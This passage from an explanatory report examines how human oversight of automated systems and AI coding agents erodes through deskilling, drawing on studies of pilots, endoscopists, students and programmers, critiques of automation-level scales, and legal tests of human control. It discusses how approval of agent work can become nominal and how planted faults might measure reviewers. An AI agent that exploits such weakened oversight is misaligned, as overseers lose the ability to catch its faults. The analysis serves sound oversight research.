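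Detecting each problem requires a different comparison. The laboratory experiments on automation failure lasted hours at most, so they mainly concern awareness. To find a lost skill, researchers have to compare people with their earlier selves. Finding a skill that people never learned requires comparing them with a similar group who learned without the machine. An organisation that looks only for falling performance will miss this last problem, because newcomers' performance was never higher.

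### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a programmed route.

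The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make, turned off. Yet when they flew an arrival that way, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on seven of 48, compared with four when the autopilot was flying.

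The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land has to climb away, and three descended below the minimum altitude. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this older way of navigating, but none still practised it.

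The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked it against the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning.

In a study by Casner and colleagues, an experimenter asked 16 pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, though with so few pilots the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.83. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the skill to do it themselves. But a pilot whose mind wandered during the test would also make mistakes without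 having lost any skill.

The larger limitation is that the researchers tested each pilot only once. They had no record of how well these pilots had navigated when newly trained, and no comparison group of pilots who still navigated regularly. Forgetting is the most likely explanation, but the experiment didn't measure it. The researchers had also told the copilot not to point out problems, and a real copilot would have caught some of these errors.

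### Doctors before and after an AI assistant

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes measurements from before the automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

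Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were alike, roughly one in 17 of the later patients had a missed adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

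The two groups of patients may not have been alike. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Counting those done with AI, the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found the drop, but they couldn't rule out an effect of the busier schedule. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

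Lost skill alone may not explain the drop in detection. In a supplementary result, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, compared with 28.4% earlier, when they had worked without any help. In randomised trials, such software has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. That should compensate for a modest loss of skill, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have lowered detection in the second period. This comparison is also uncertain, because the difference was not statistically significant.

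Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill that the doctors had built over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the software. That would be a change in attention or habit, which might reverse much faster than a loss of skill. A commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal" about colonoscopy with AI assistance.

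### Learning with the answer available

The evidence on newcomers is stronger in one respect, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the pupils practised on set problems and then took an exam without help. For the practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was given the correct solutions and told to offer hints rather than answers.

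| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 13.7 points higher | 5.4 points lower |
| GPT Tutor | 36.1 points higher | No clear difference |

In relative terms, GPT Base improved the practice scores by 48% and lowered the exam scores by 17%. The pupils who used it didn't think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

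Bastani and colleagues concluded that the pupils were copying. They most often asked GPT Base for the answer, which it got right only about half the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered scores on the practice problems but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. If pupils had absorbed the faulty reasoning, they should have repeated it in the exam.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its accuracy and its refusal to give answers, so the experiment can't show which feature prevented the harm. The exam also came straight after the practice, so it measured what pupils learned in one lesson rather than what they knew at the end of the year.

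Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. That group was not significantly faster on the tasks either, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

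The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI programmer. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. A typical person in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

Shen and Tamkin's study covered one library and about an hour's work, and nobody's job depended on learning the library. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a much older model than those in use in late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chatbots do because agents require less human participation, but they didn't test an agent.

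Interviews suggest that something similar may be happening at work. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior developers interviewed felt that they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. The juniors had mostly stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, and now asked mainly about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. These are people's impressions of their own learning, and the Turkish pupils' impressions were wrong, although the pupils were too optimistic.

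### The same role with different results

Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. In the March 2026 version of the paper, those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests they took without it, and the advantage remained a week later. They had spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share looking for information. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, reported a benefit among 334 university students preparing for an exam. FutureEd covered a June 2026 working paper that points the other way, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, about students doing mathematics.

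These results are compatible if what matters is how people use the assistance. AI that saves a student the trouble of formatting an essay leaves more time for the subject, whereas AI that solves the practice problem removes the practice. Shen and Tamkin's recordings fit this explanation. They sorted most of the programmers with AI into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
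|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

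The two people in the first row and the four in the fourth all had the AI write code that they then put into their own program. The group that asked follow-up questions averaged 86% on the quiz, and the other averaged 39%. Any scale of automation would give the AI the same level in both cases, because the questions didn't change who wrote the code or who accepted it. The groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions.

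Levels can sometimes reflect the difference between tools like GPT Base and GPT Tutor. On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, GPT Base is at level 4 because it suggests one answer, while GPT Tutor belongs lower because it mostly withholds the answer. But designers can also encourage learning without changing who does what. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people relied less on AI assistants when they received metacognitive feedback, which draws their attention to how they are thinking.

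### Month 1 and month 12

Suppose a programmer who has spent years building a shop's refund system starts working with a coding agent. The agent edits and tests the code by itself, then asks the programmer to approve each release. For a year, nobody changes the agent's settings or upgrades it.

The programmer's understanding can decline even without any forgetting, because the code itself changes. Suppose the agent replaces a share *s* of the code each month, and the programmer reads a share *q* of the new code closely enough to understand it. If the agent is equally likely to replace any part, the share of the system that the programmer understands after *t* months is:

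*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)^*t*

With *s* at 10% and *q* at 20%, the programmer understands 92% of the code after one month and 43% after twelve. The share would eventually approach 20%. Forgetting or reading less closely would speed up the decline. These figures and the others below are invented.

| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | The agent | The agent |
| Who approves a release | The programmer | The programmer |
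| Releases approved | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Share of the code the programmer understands | 92% | 43% |
| Planted faults the programmer refuses | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Time to fix a serious fault without the agent | An hour | Two days |

The first three rows are the same in both months and include almost everything the scales use, so the agent's level doesn't change on any of the scales. It stays at level 5 for its releases on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, level 4 on the scales of both Feng and colleagues and Morris and colleagues, and A3 on Zheng and colleagues' permission scale. The last three rows describe the person, and the scales don't use them. Morris and colleagues list deskilling as a risk of using AI, but an agent's level doesn't depend on whether deskilling has happened.

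Approval records wouldn't necessarily reveal the change either. The programmer might approve 95% of releases in both month 1 and month 12, refusing one in month 1 because it would pay some customers twice and one in month 12 because it arrived during a busy sale.

Suppose the programmer leaves, and the company hires someone who has always worked with agents. The new programmer might reject three of 20 planted faults from the first week. The company would see no decline and might reasonably believe this is how well people review code.

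The company could have the programmer write one release a week by hand, much as Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for part of each shift. That might greatly improve the programmer's judgement of the other releases, but the agent's level for them would stay the same.

### Compilers and calculators

The best reason to think that none of this matters is that people have always used tools they don't understand. A compiler translates code from a language people can read into instructions for a processor. Few programmers could follow its output, and most couldn't write one, yet nobody thinks the compiler decides what their software does. Many people who use calculators have forgotten how to do long division. If all these people are still in charge, perhaps the programmer in month 12 is too, and has merely stopped doing work that no longer needs a person.

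Bastani and colleagues answer that ChatGPT differs from a calculator because it covers a much wider range of intellectual skills and is often wrong. The second difference was a convincing reason to preserve human understanding when the chatbot got half of its answers wrong, but that reason weakens as models improve and would no longer apply to a reliable AI.

A more lasting difference is in what each machine chooses. A programming language has rules for what each line means, and a working compiler chooses only between translations that follow those rules. Its choices can make the refund system faster or slower, but they can't change who gets a refund. An agent told to "make refunds simpler" has to decide which customers qualify, how long they have to apply and what happens in a dispute. Even an agent that never made a coding error would make those decisions, and the programmer would need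 to understand the result to know what they were.

People can therefore stay in charge of a process they don't understand if they have specified exactly what counts as a correct result, and if something other than the machine's own report would reveal an incorrect one. A compiler usually meets both conditions because the programming language defines a correct translation and the compiler's many users notice errors. A calculator also meets them for anyone who knows which calculation they want.

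### A proof that nobody has to understand

A recent proof meets these conditions unusually well. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

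According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all. Yet Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed that version.

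Lean checks only that a proof supports its final statement, so someone still had to understand that statement and the definitions it uses well enough to confirm that they express the Riemann hypothesis. But those are a tiny part of the text, and mathematicians understood the conjecture long before anyone could prove it.

If Claude had made a false step nine million lines in, Lean would have rejected the proof, and so would a mathematician who understood none of it but relied on Lean's result. A sign of effective autonomy is that a person would accept a bad proposal as readily as a good one, and this mathematician would not. The compiler objection succeeds in this case because Claude's choices determined how the proof went but couldn't make a false statement pass as true.

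Lean's check shows only whether the hypothesis is true. A mathematician may also want to know why it is true, or whether the same ideas would solve another problem. Lean's check doesn't cover those questions, so someone who can't follow the proof would have to ask the AI and trust its reply.

### Work without such a check

Most of the work people delegate falls well short of this standard. A programmer could rely on a formal check, much as a mathematician does, for parts of a program that have an exact definition of success, such as a function that alphabetizes names, but "a fair refund policy" has no such definition. Ordinary software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and if the agent writes the tests as well as the code, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

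In other work, it is clear what counts as a mistake, but mistakes stay hidden. A doctor should find an adenoma if there is one, but an examination that misses it looks the same on the day as one of a healthy bowel. The recommendations of ExxonMobil's engineering adviser are similarly hard to check. In such cases, most of the protection comes from the person's own understanding.

In many tasks, an independent check catches some faults but not all. Let *v* be the share of faults that the check catches, and *r* the share of the remaining faults that the person catches. Together, the check and the person catch *v* + (1 − *v*)*r* of all faults. If planted faults are a fair guide to those that a check would miss, the programmer's *r* fell from 60% in month 1 to 15% in month 12.

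| Share of faults the check catches | Stopped in month 1 | Stopped in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 91.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 32% |

The programmer's decline more than doubles the share of faults that get through when the check is weak, from 32% to 68%, but makes no difference when the check is perfect. The programmer has the same role in every row, so we can't judge whether the decline matters from the level alone, without also knowing how good the check is.

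Even a high *v* can be misleading, because the faults that a check misses may be the important ones. A test can easily detect that a refund page fails to load, but it is much less likely to detect that the page runs without errors and denies refunds to people who are entitled to them.

### Explaining the work on video

Machines can check many results in theoretical computer science, yet STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, has started to test whether authors understand their own papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to produce a paper on an important problem without understanding it. The committee's experimental rules for 2027 require a video of an author explaining the work with every submission. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public, with the authors' names on them.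 Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

The committee has reason to worry about volume, since the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice as many as previous editions drew. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a parallel proposal from a group of theory faculty for hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their own work.

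The video requirement directly tests understanding because it examines the author rather than the paper. Two authors might submit equally correct papers with the same help from the same AI, and only one might be able to explain why the main idea works. The requirement also applies to computer-verified results, which suggests that the committee wants more from its authors than correct theorems.

An author can still pass a video test fairly easily without understanding the paper. They can ask an AI for a script, rehearse it and record it several times, and only one author per paper has to appear. It would be harder to prepare for unexpected questions, such as where the proof would fail if one of its assumptions were false. The programmer in month 12 could probably read out the agent's summary of a release fluently, but might not be able to say, if asked, which customers would lose money because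 of it.

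## Would another kind of test find the line better?

Years before anyone ranked AI agents, some researchers wanted to stop using levels. They proposed other ways to examine what people and machines do together, though their aim was to design better machines rather than to find where a tool becomes autonomous. Philosophers and lawmakers have since added tests of human control that don't use levels.

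### The case for abandoning levels

By 2012 the US military services were turning the Sheridan–Verplank scale into roadmaps, with each level a milestone for engineers to reach. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed many of the studies behind this work. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels.

The Board pointed out that Sheridan wanted a vocabulary to describe how a person and a computer were sharing work at a given moment. The roadmaps instead assumed that a vehicle had one level for a whole mission and that higher levels were harder to build. But a drone can be at two levels at once, as when it flies between waypoints by itself while a person aims its camera. Its level can also change mid-mission, as when it loses its radio link and returns to base unaided.

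The Board also thought that focusing on levels had made engineers neglect the people using the machines. The resulting designs worked in expected conditions but performed poorly in others, and the services needed extra staff to compensate. However, the Board blamed hurried wartime deployment for some of the same problems, so it is hard to tell how much the focus on levels contributed.

The Board wanted designers to look at a system in three ways instead of using levels. They would consider everyone who uses it, from the operator of one vehicle to the mission commander. They would follow how the work is divided throughout the mission, from planning to landing. They would also write down the trade-offs; for example, a plan optimised for expected conditions may be difficult to revise.

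The Board's approach is a better guide to designing a drone than a level from one to ten, but it doesn't draw a line between tools and autonomous systems. The Board counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, which would include holding a steady altitude. It also reassured commanders that humans supervise every system to some degree, but that is true in a formal sense even when the supervisor isn't paying attention.

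Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues agreed with the Board in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). Like Johnson and colleagues, they divided autonomy into self-sufficiency, or managing without help, and self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because a mistake would have been so serious that a large team of engineers managed them closely. A machine that is more self-directed than self-sufficient has more freedom than it can handle. ExxonMobil's separate scales for capability and permission make much the same distinction.

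Bradshaw and colleagues also warned that people working with a machine that has plenty of both properties may not understand it. They took the phrase "strong silent automation" from their co-author David Woods to describe machines that do a lot and communicate little. A programmer who has lost track of an agent's code has this problem, but measuring the two properties wouldn't reveal it, since the agent may be just as capable and free as it was a year earlier.

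They gave seven reasons to reject levels, including that levels don't always have a clear order, make simultaneous activities look sequential, and give little information about teamwork. They also argued that a machine's autonomy depends on its task and circumstances. A thermostat is self-sufficient and self-directed at keeping a room warm, but not if it goes out of calibration or someone takes it to Antarctica.

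### The 2018 dispute

David Kaber, who devised the 1999 scale with Endsley, accepted in a 2018 article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. He proposed more detailed levels that would describe how people respond to each one. The journal published the article with replies from other researchers.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail wouldn't fix a faulty concept. They singled out the four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that didn't use students as participants. For routine performance, tau was +1 in one experiment, −.82 in another and 0 in the other two, an average of about +.05, compared with +.51 for the whole set. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found a relation with the degree of automation. Four experiments are too few to rule out an effect, and only one measured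 how well people took over by hand. But the results give designers of complex workplaces little reason to rely on the model.

Jamieson and Skraaning also described several airlines whose written policies ranked cockpit automation in a simple order. Pilots could switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that had no such order, and the airlines dropped the ranks. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels of automation asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop is only an anecdote, but the airlines' experience is more persuasive because they had tried the ranks in operation.

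The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee that Endsley chaired, summarises the defence that Kaber and Endsley made:

- Levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, by setting out the ways to share control of a function.
- They let researchers study how automation affects awareness, workload and performance.
- They can change during a task.
- Designers have to decide how much to automate in any case.

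The last point is hard to deny, since the Defense Science Board's own framework tells designers to divide the work explicitly.

Wickens, one of the researchers behind the lumberjack effect, also defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others would answer some of Kaber's concerns. "Degree of automation" is one such simplification, since it merges levels and stages into one ranking. Researchers still use it, for example in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025). Sheridan was less hopeful, writing in a reply quoted by the trade publication EE World that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

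The two sides were partly arguing about different uses, since levels can work reasonably well for setting up an experiment but poorly for running a cockpit. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, later suggested using levels to sketch a new system and the critics' methods to work out its details.

This defence greatly weakens the case for using levels to find the point where a tool becomes autonomous. If levels can change from minute to minute and differ between functions, a system as a whole doesn't have a level that could cross a line. Some US fighter aircraft have a system that takes over from the pilot for a few seconds, without the pilot's permission, when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives. The level of automation during those seconds doesn't show who decides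 when the level changes. Here the machine decides, though it follows a rule that people chose in advance.

### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote the 2013 article, and his colleagues developed an alternative called coactive design. Its central idea is interdependence, the ways the person and the machine rely on each other.

A designer first breaks the job into small tasks and lists the abilities each one needs. For each ability, the designer rates whether each of the two parties could do the task reliably, do it unreliably, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. The designer also rates whether each party, as a helper, could make the task faster, make it more reliable, provide essential help, or provide no help. The ratings show where one party needs the other or could benefit from its help.

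For each of those places, the designer then works out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct. Observability means that each can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and knows. Predictability means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means that each can influence what the other does. Here is how this might look for a coding agent that changes a shop's refund system:

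| Requirement | What the programmer needs | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | A list of the customers a release would affect | A sign that the programmer has opened the list |
| Predict | To know what the agent does when the policy is unclear | To know roughly how long a review takes |
| Direct | A way to stop or change a release | A way to get a question about the policy answered |

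Adding the list of affected customers could make the programmer much better at judging releases without changing the agent's level. Coactive design therefore covers part of what levels leave out. Applying it would also have revealed the problem with the Boeing 747 whose autopilot masked a failing engine, because the crew could not observe how hard the autopilot was working.

A designer can check most of these requirements without knowing who will use the system, which is convenient but limits what the check can show. A list of affected customers is observable even if nobody opens it, and an approver who says yes to everything is predictable to the agent.

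### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep such control but not on what it meant. Some scholars thought careful planning before an attack was enough. Others insisted that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control using two conditions, tracking and tracing, both adapted from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions. They argued that a person doesn't control a system just by being part of it. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is necessary to the process but has no information with which to influence it.

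Tracking means that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that knowing something takes more than being right about it. The belief must also depend on the truth, so a person who knows it is raining wouldn't believe it was raining if it were dry.

Suppose a commander has a strong reason not to attack a building with children in it. A weapon system tracks that reason if it would not attack when children are there and would not report children in an empty building. It must also change its behaviour if the commander's reasons change. Getting the right result once isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called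 a husky in the snow a wolf.

An inspector could use Nozick's idea to measure whether a reviewer's decisions depend on the facts. The inspector could prepare 100 sound releases, then copy each one and change one detail to introduce a serious fault. The figures below are invented.

| Reviewer | Sound releases rejected | Faulty releases rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and understands | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
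| Reads but no longer understands | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault, even though the faults don't affect the reviewer's decisions. The difference between the rejection rates for faulty and sound items reveals this, which the share of faults rejected can't do alone.

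Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to the whole system, though, including the machine, its designers and the laws it follows. The reasons that matter need not be the operator's, so a car that refuses to exceed the speed limit may be tracking the lawmakers' reasons even when it goes against the driver's. A machine could pass the test with nobody watching it if it did everything its makers and users would want. A machine serving an evil purpose could also pass, because being under control doesn't make its conduct good.

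Tracing concerns the people responsible for an outcome. A drunk driver may be unable to drive properly at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink. With a complex machine, it may trace back to someone other than the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow a proper response in an emergency, but has to trust engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If the engineers or inspectors did their work badly, they may be responsible.

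Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A company therefore fails this test if it names a responsible manager who has no idea how its agent works, or if its engineers understand the agent but think its results are somebody else's concern.

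These conditions come closer than levels do to what people mean by being in charge, but they are hard to apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that someone must choose how reliable a system's tracking has to be, and that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. A shop's lawyer, accountant and customers might each list different reasons for the refund system to track.

### Two legal tests

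The January 2023 edition of the US military's Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that its operator can override still counts as autonomous if it would attack when the operator did nothing. The directive therefore draws the line between levels 5 and 6 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, so a missile that steers itself to a chosen target can be semi-autonomous.

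The classification affects how strictly a weapon is reviewed. A later Defense Science Board report, quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), stressed that the original 2012 directive did not prohibit any autonomous weapons but required a much more rigorous review before anyone developed them.

Because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, officials can apply it by examining the weapon, but they learn much less from it about the operator. If software proposes 50 targets and an operator approves them all without looking, the operator has formally selected them and the weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive separately requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. That requirement is closer to the real concern, but the directive gives no measure of what is appropriate.

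Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concentrates on the overseer. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can do five things, as far as the circumstances require:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
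- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

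Article 14 explicitly names over-reliance as a problem, but a reviewer who is aware of the tendency, and has even passed a training course on it, could still approve everything. Article 14 also sets no pass mark, such as the share of the system's mistakes an overseer should catch.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Anyone relying on Article 14 needs to check which date applies to the system.

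### Three people who may not be deciding

Three cases show how the tests differ:

- **The sleeping driver** is in a Level 2 car that is steering itself along a motorway.
- **The automatic approver** could judge a coding agent's releases but accepts all of them unread.
- **The outpaced reviewer** reads every release carefully but no longer understands the code well enough to tell a sound one from a faulty one.

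A test catches a case if its result would change when an alert and competent person took over. A test that gave the same result whether the driver was asleep or awake, for example, would not be detecting sleep. The table applies the idea behind each legal test rather than the law itself, because the directive covers only weapons, the AI Act leaves most rules for cars to separate laws, and an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system.

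| Test | Sleeping driver | Automatic approver | Outpaced reviewer | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coactive design | Yes; the driver can't observe the car or respond to it | No; the approver could observe and direct the agent | Yes, if the reviewer can't predict what a release will do | Mostly, by testing each requirement |
| Tracking | Only for hazards the car misses | Only for faults the agent misses | Only for faults the agent misses | Partly; people must first agree on the relevant reasons |
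| Tracing | Usually not; the driver knew the duty to stay awake | Usually not; the approver understands the agent | Yes, unless somebody else understands it | Partly, by questioning the people involved |
| Directive 3000.09 | No; the car steers without further input either way | No; a person approves each release | No; a person approves each release | Yes, from the design |
| Article 14 | Partly; the car's design may not keep drivers alert | Partly; the design may encourage over-reliance | Yes, if someone checks the reviewer's competence | Poorly; there is no pass mark |

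The directive's test is the easiest to apply, but it catches none of the three because it depends on the machine and the formal procedure, which are the same whoever holds the job. The tests that depend on the person do better, but an inspector using them has to examine the person as well as the product, and repeat this as the person changes.

The automatic approver, who approves everything unread, is the most obvious failure in the table but the hardest to detect. Coactive design, tracing and much of Article 14 concern what a person is able to do, and this person can do everything required. The failure shows only in the approver's behaviour. The paired releases would reveal it, because the approver would accept both copies every time.

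The result in the tracking row is odd because the degree to which each person counts as a failure depends on how many mistakes the machine makes. As machines improve, all three gradually stop counting as failures. This may seem sensible to someone who cares mainly about outcomes, since a sleeping passenger in a car that never needs help endangers no one. But it should not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the person is still deciding, because the person is doing no more than before.

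### One point or a gradual change

Formal authority can change at a single point, because a release either waits for approval or doesn't, and a company can switch from one to the other in a second. The Directive and the Sheridan–Verplank scale both have a boundary at that point.

A person's actual influence doesn't simply switch on or off. It depends on authority, attention and understanding, which can change separately and at different speeds. Someone who approves requests automatically has stopped paying attention, while a reviewer who can't keep up with the system has lost understanding, so it makes little sense to rank them on a single scale of lost control.

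One can still compare their effects on the outcome, using the same multiplication as for requests that only sometimes reach a person. A reviewer who looks properly at a share *a* of the releases, and would recognise a share *u* of the faults in them, stops *a* × *u* of all faults if the two are independent. The automatic approver might have *a* = 0 and *u* = 90%, and so stop no faults. The outpaced reviewer might have *a* = 100% and *u* = 3%, and so stop 3%. A third reviewer, who looks at half of the releases and recognises half of the faults in them, stops 25%.

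This avoids the arbitrary weights needed to add up levels from different stages. Attention and understanding multiply because a person needs both at once to catch a fault. But the result is still gradual. If understanding falls from 60% to 3% over two years, the reviewer's influence falls with it, and no single month marks when the agent took over.

The point where a reviewer has zero influence is nearly impossible to identify. A reviewer who catches 3% of faults has about a 54% chance of missing all 20 planted faults, and would then look exactly like someone who catches none. Zero would also be a strange place to draw the line, because a person who stops three faults in 100 isn't meaningfully in charge of the other 97.

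The experiments on taking over from automation do not rule out sharper changes in some jobs. According to Kaber's summary of the 2018 papers, Wickens wanted to revise the levels partly to account for sudden changes in how people respond. Even if researchers confirm some sudden changes, these may well occur at different points for different jobs.

### Using a vague boundary

This difficulty resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Most people conclude that "heap" is vague, not that there are no heaps. Similarly, a reviewer who catches 60% of planted faults and rarely rejects sound work clearly has a say in the outcome, and one who catches none has almost no say, even if nobody can name the percentage that separates the two.

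Laws often put an exact number on a gradual change. Alcohol impairs driving little by little, but a drink-driving law needs a limit. In 2014 Scotland lowered its limit to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while England's stayed at 80. A driver with 60 was equally impaired in both countries but over the limit only in Scotland. Both limits were useful because the police could measure blood alcohol and because it was closely related to the danger. A limit on how much a person's approval may decline would also need something measurable and closely related to the danger. Planted faults could provide that measure if they resembled real ones.

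The right limit also depends on what is at stake. As before, if a share *e* of an agent's proposals are faulty and the reviewer catches a share *r* of those, *e*(1 − *r*) get through. If an organisation will let through at most a share *m*, *r* must be at least 1 − *m*/*e*.

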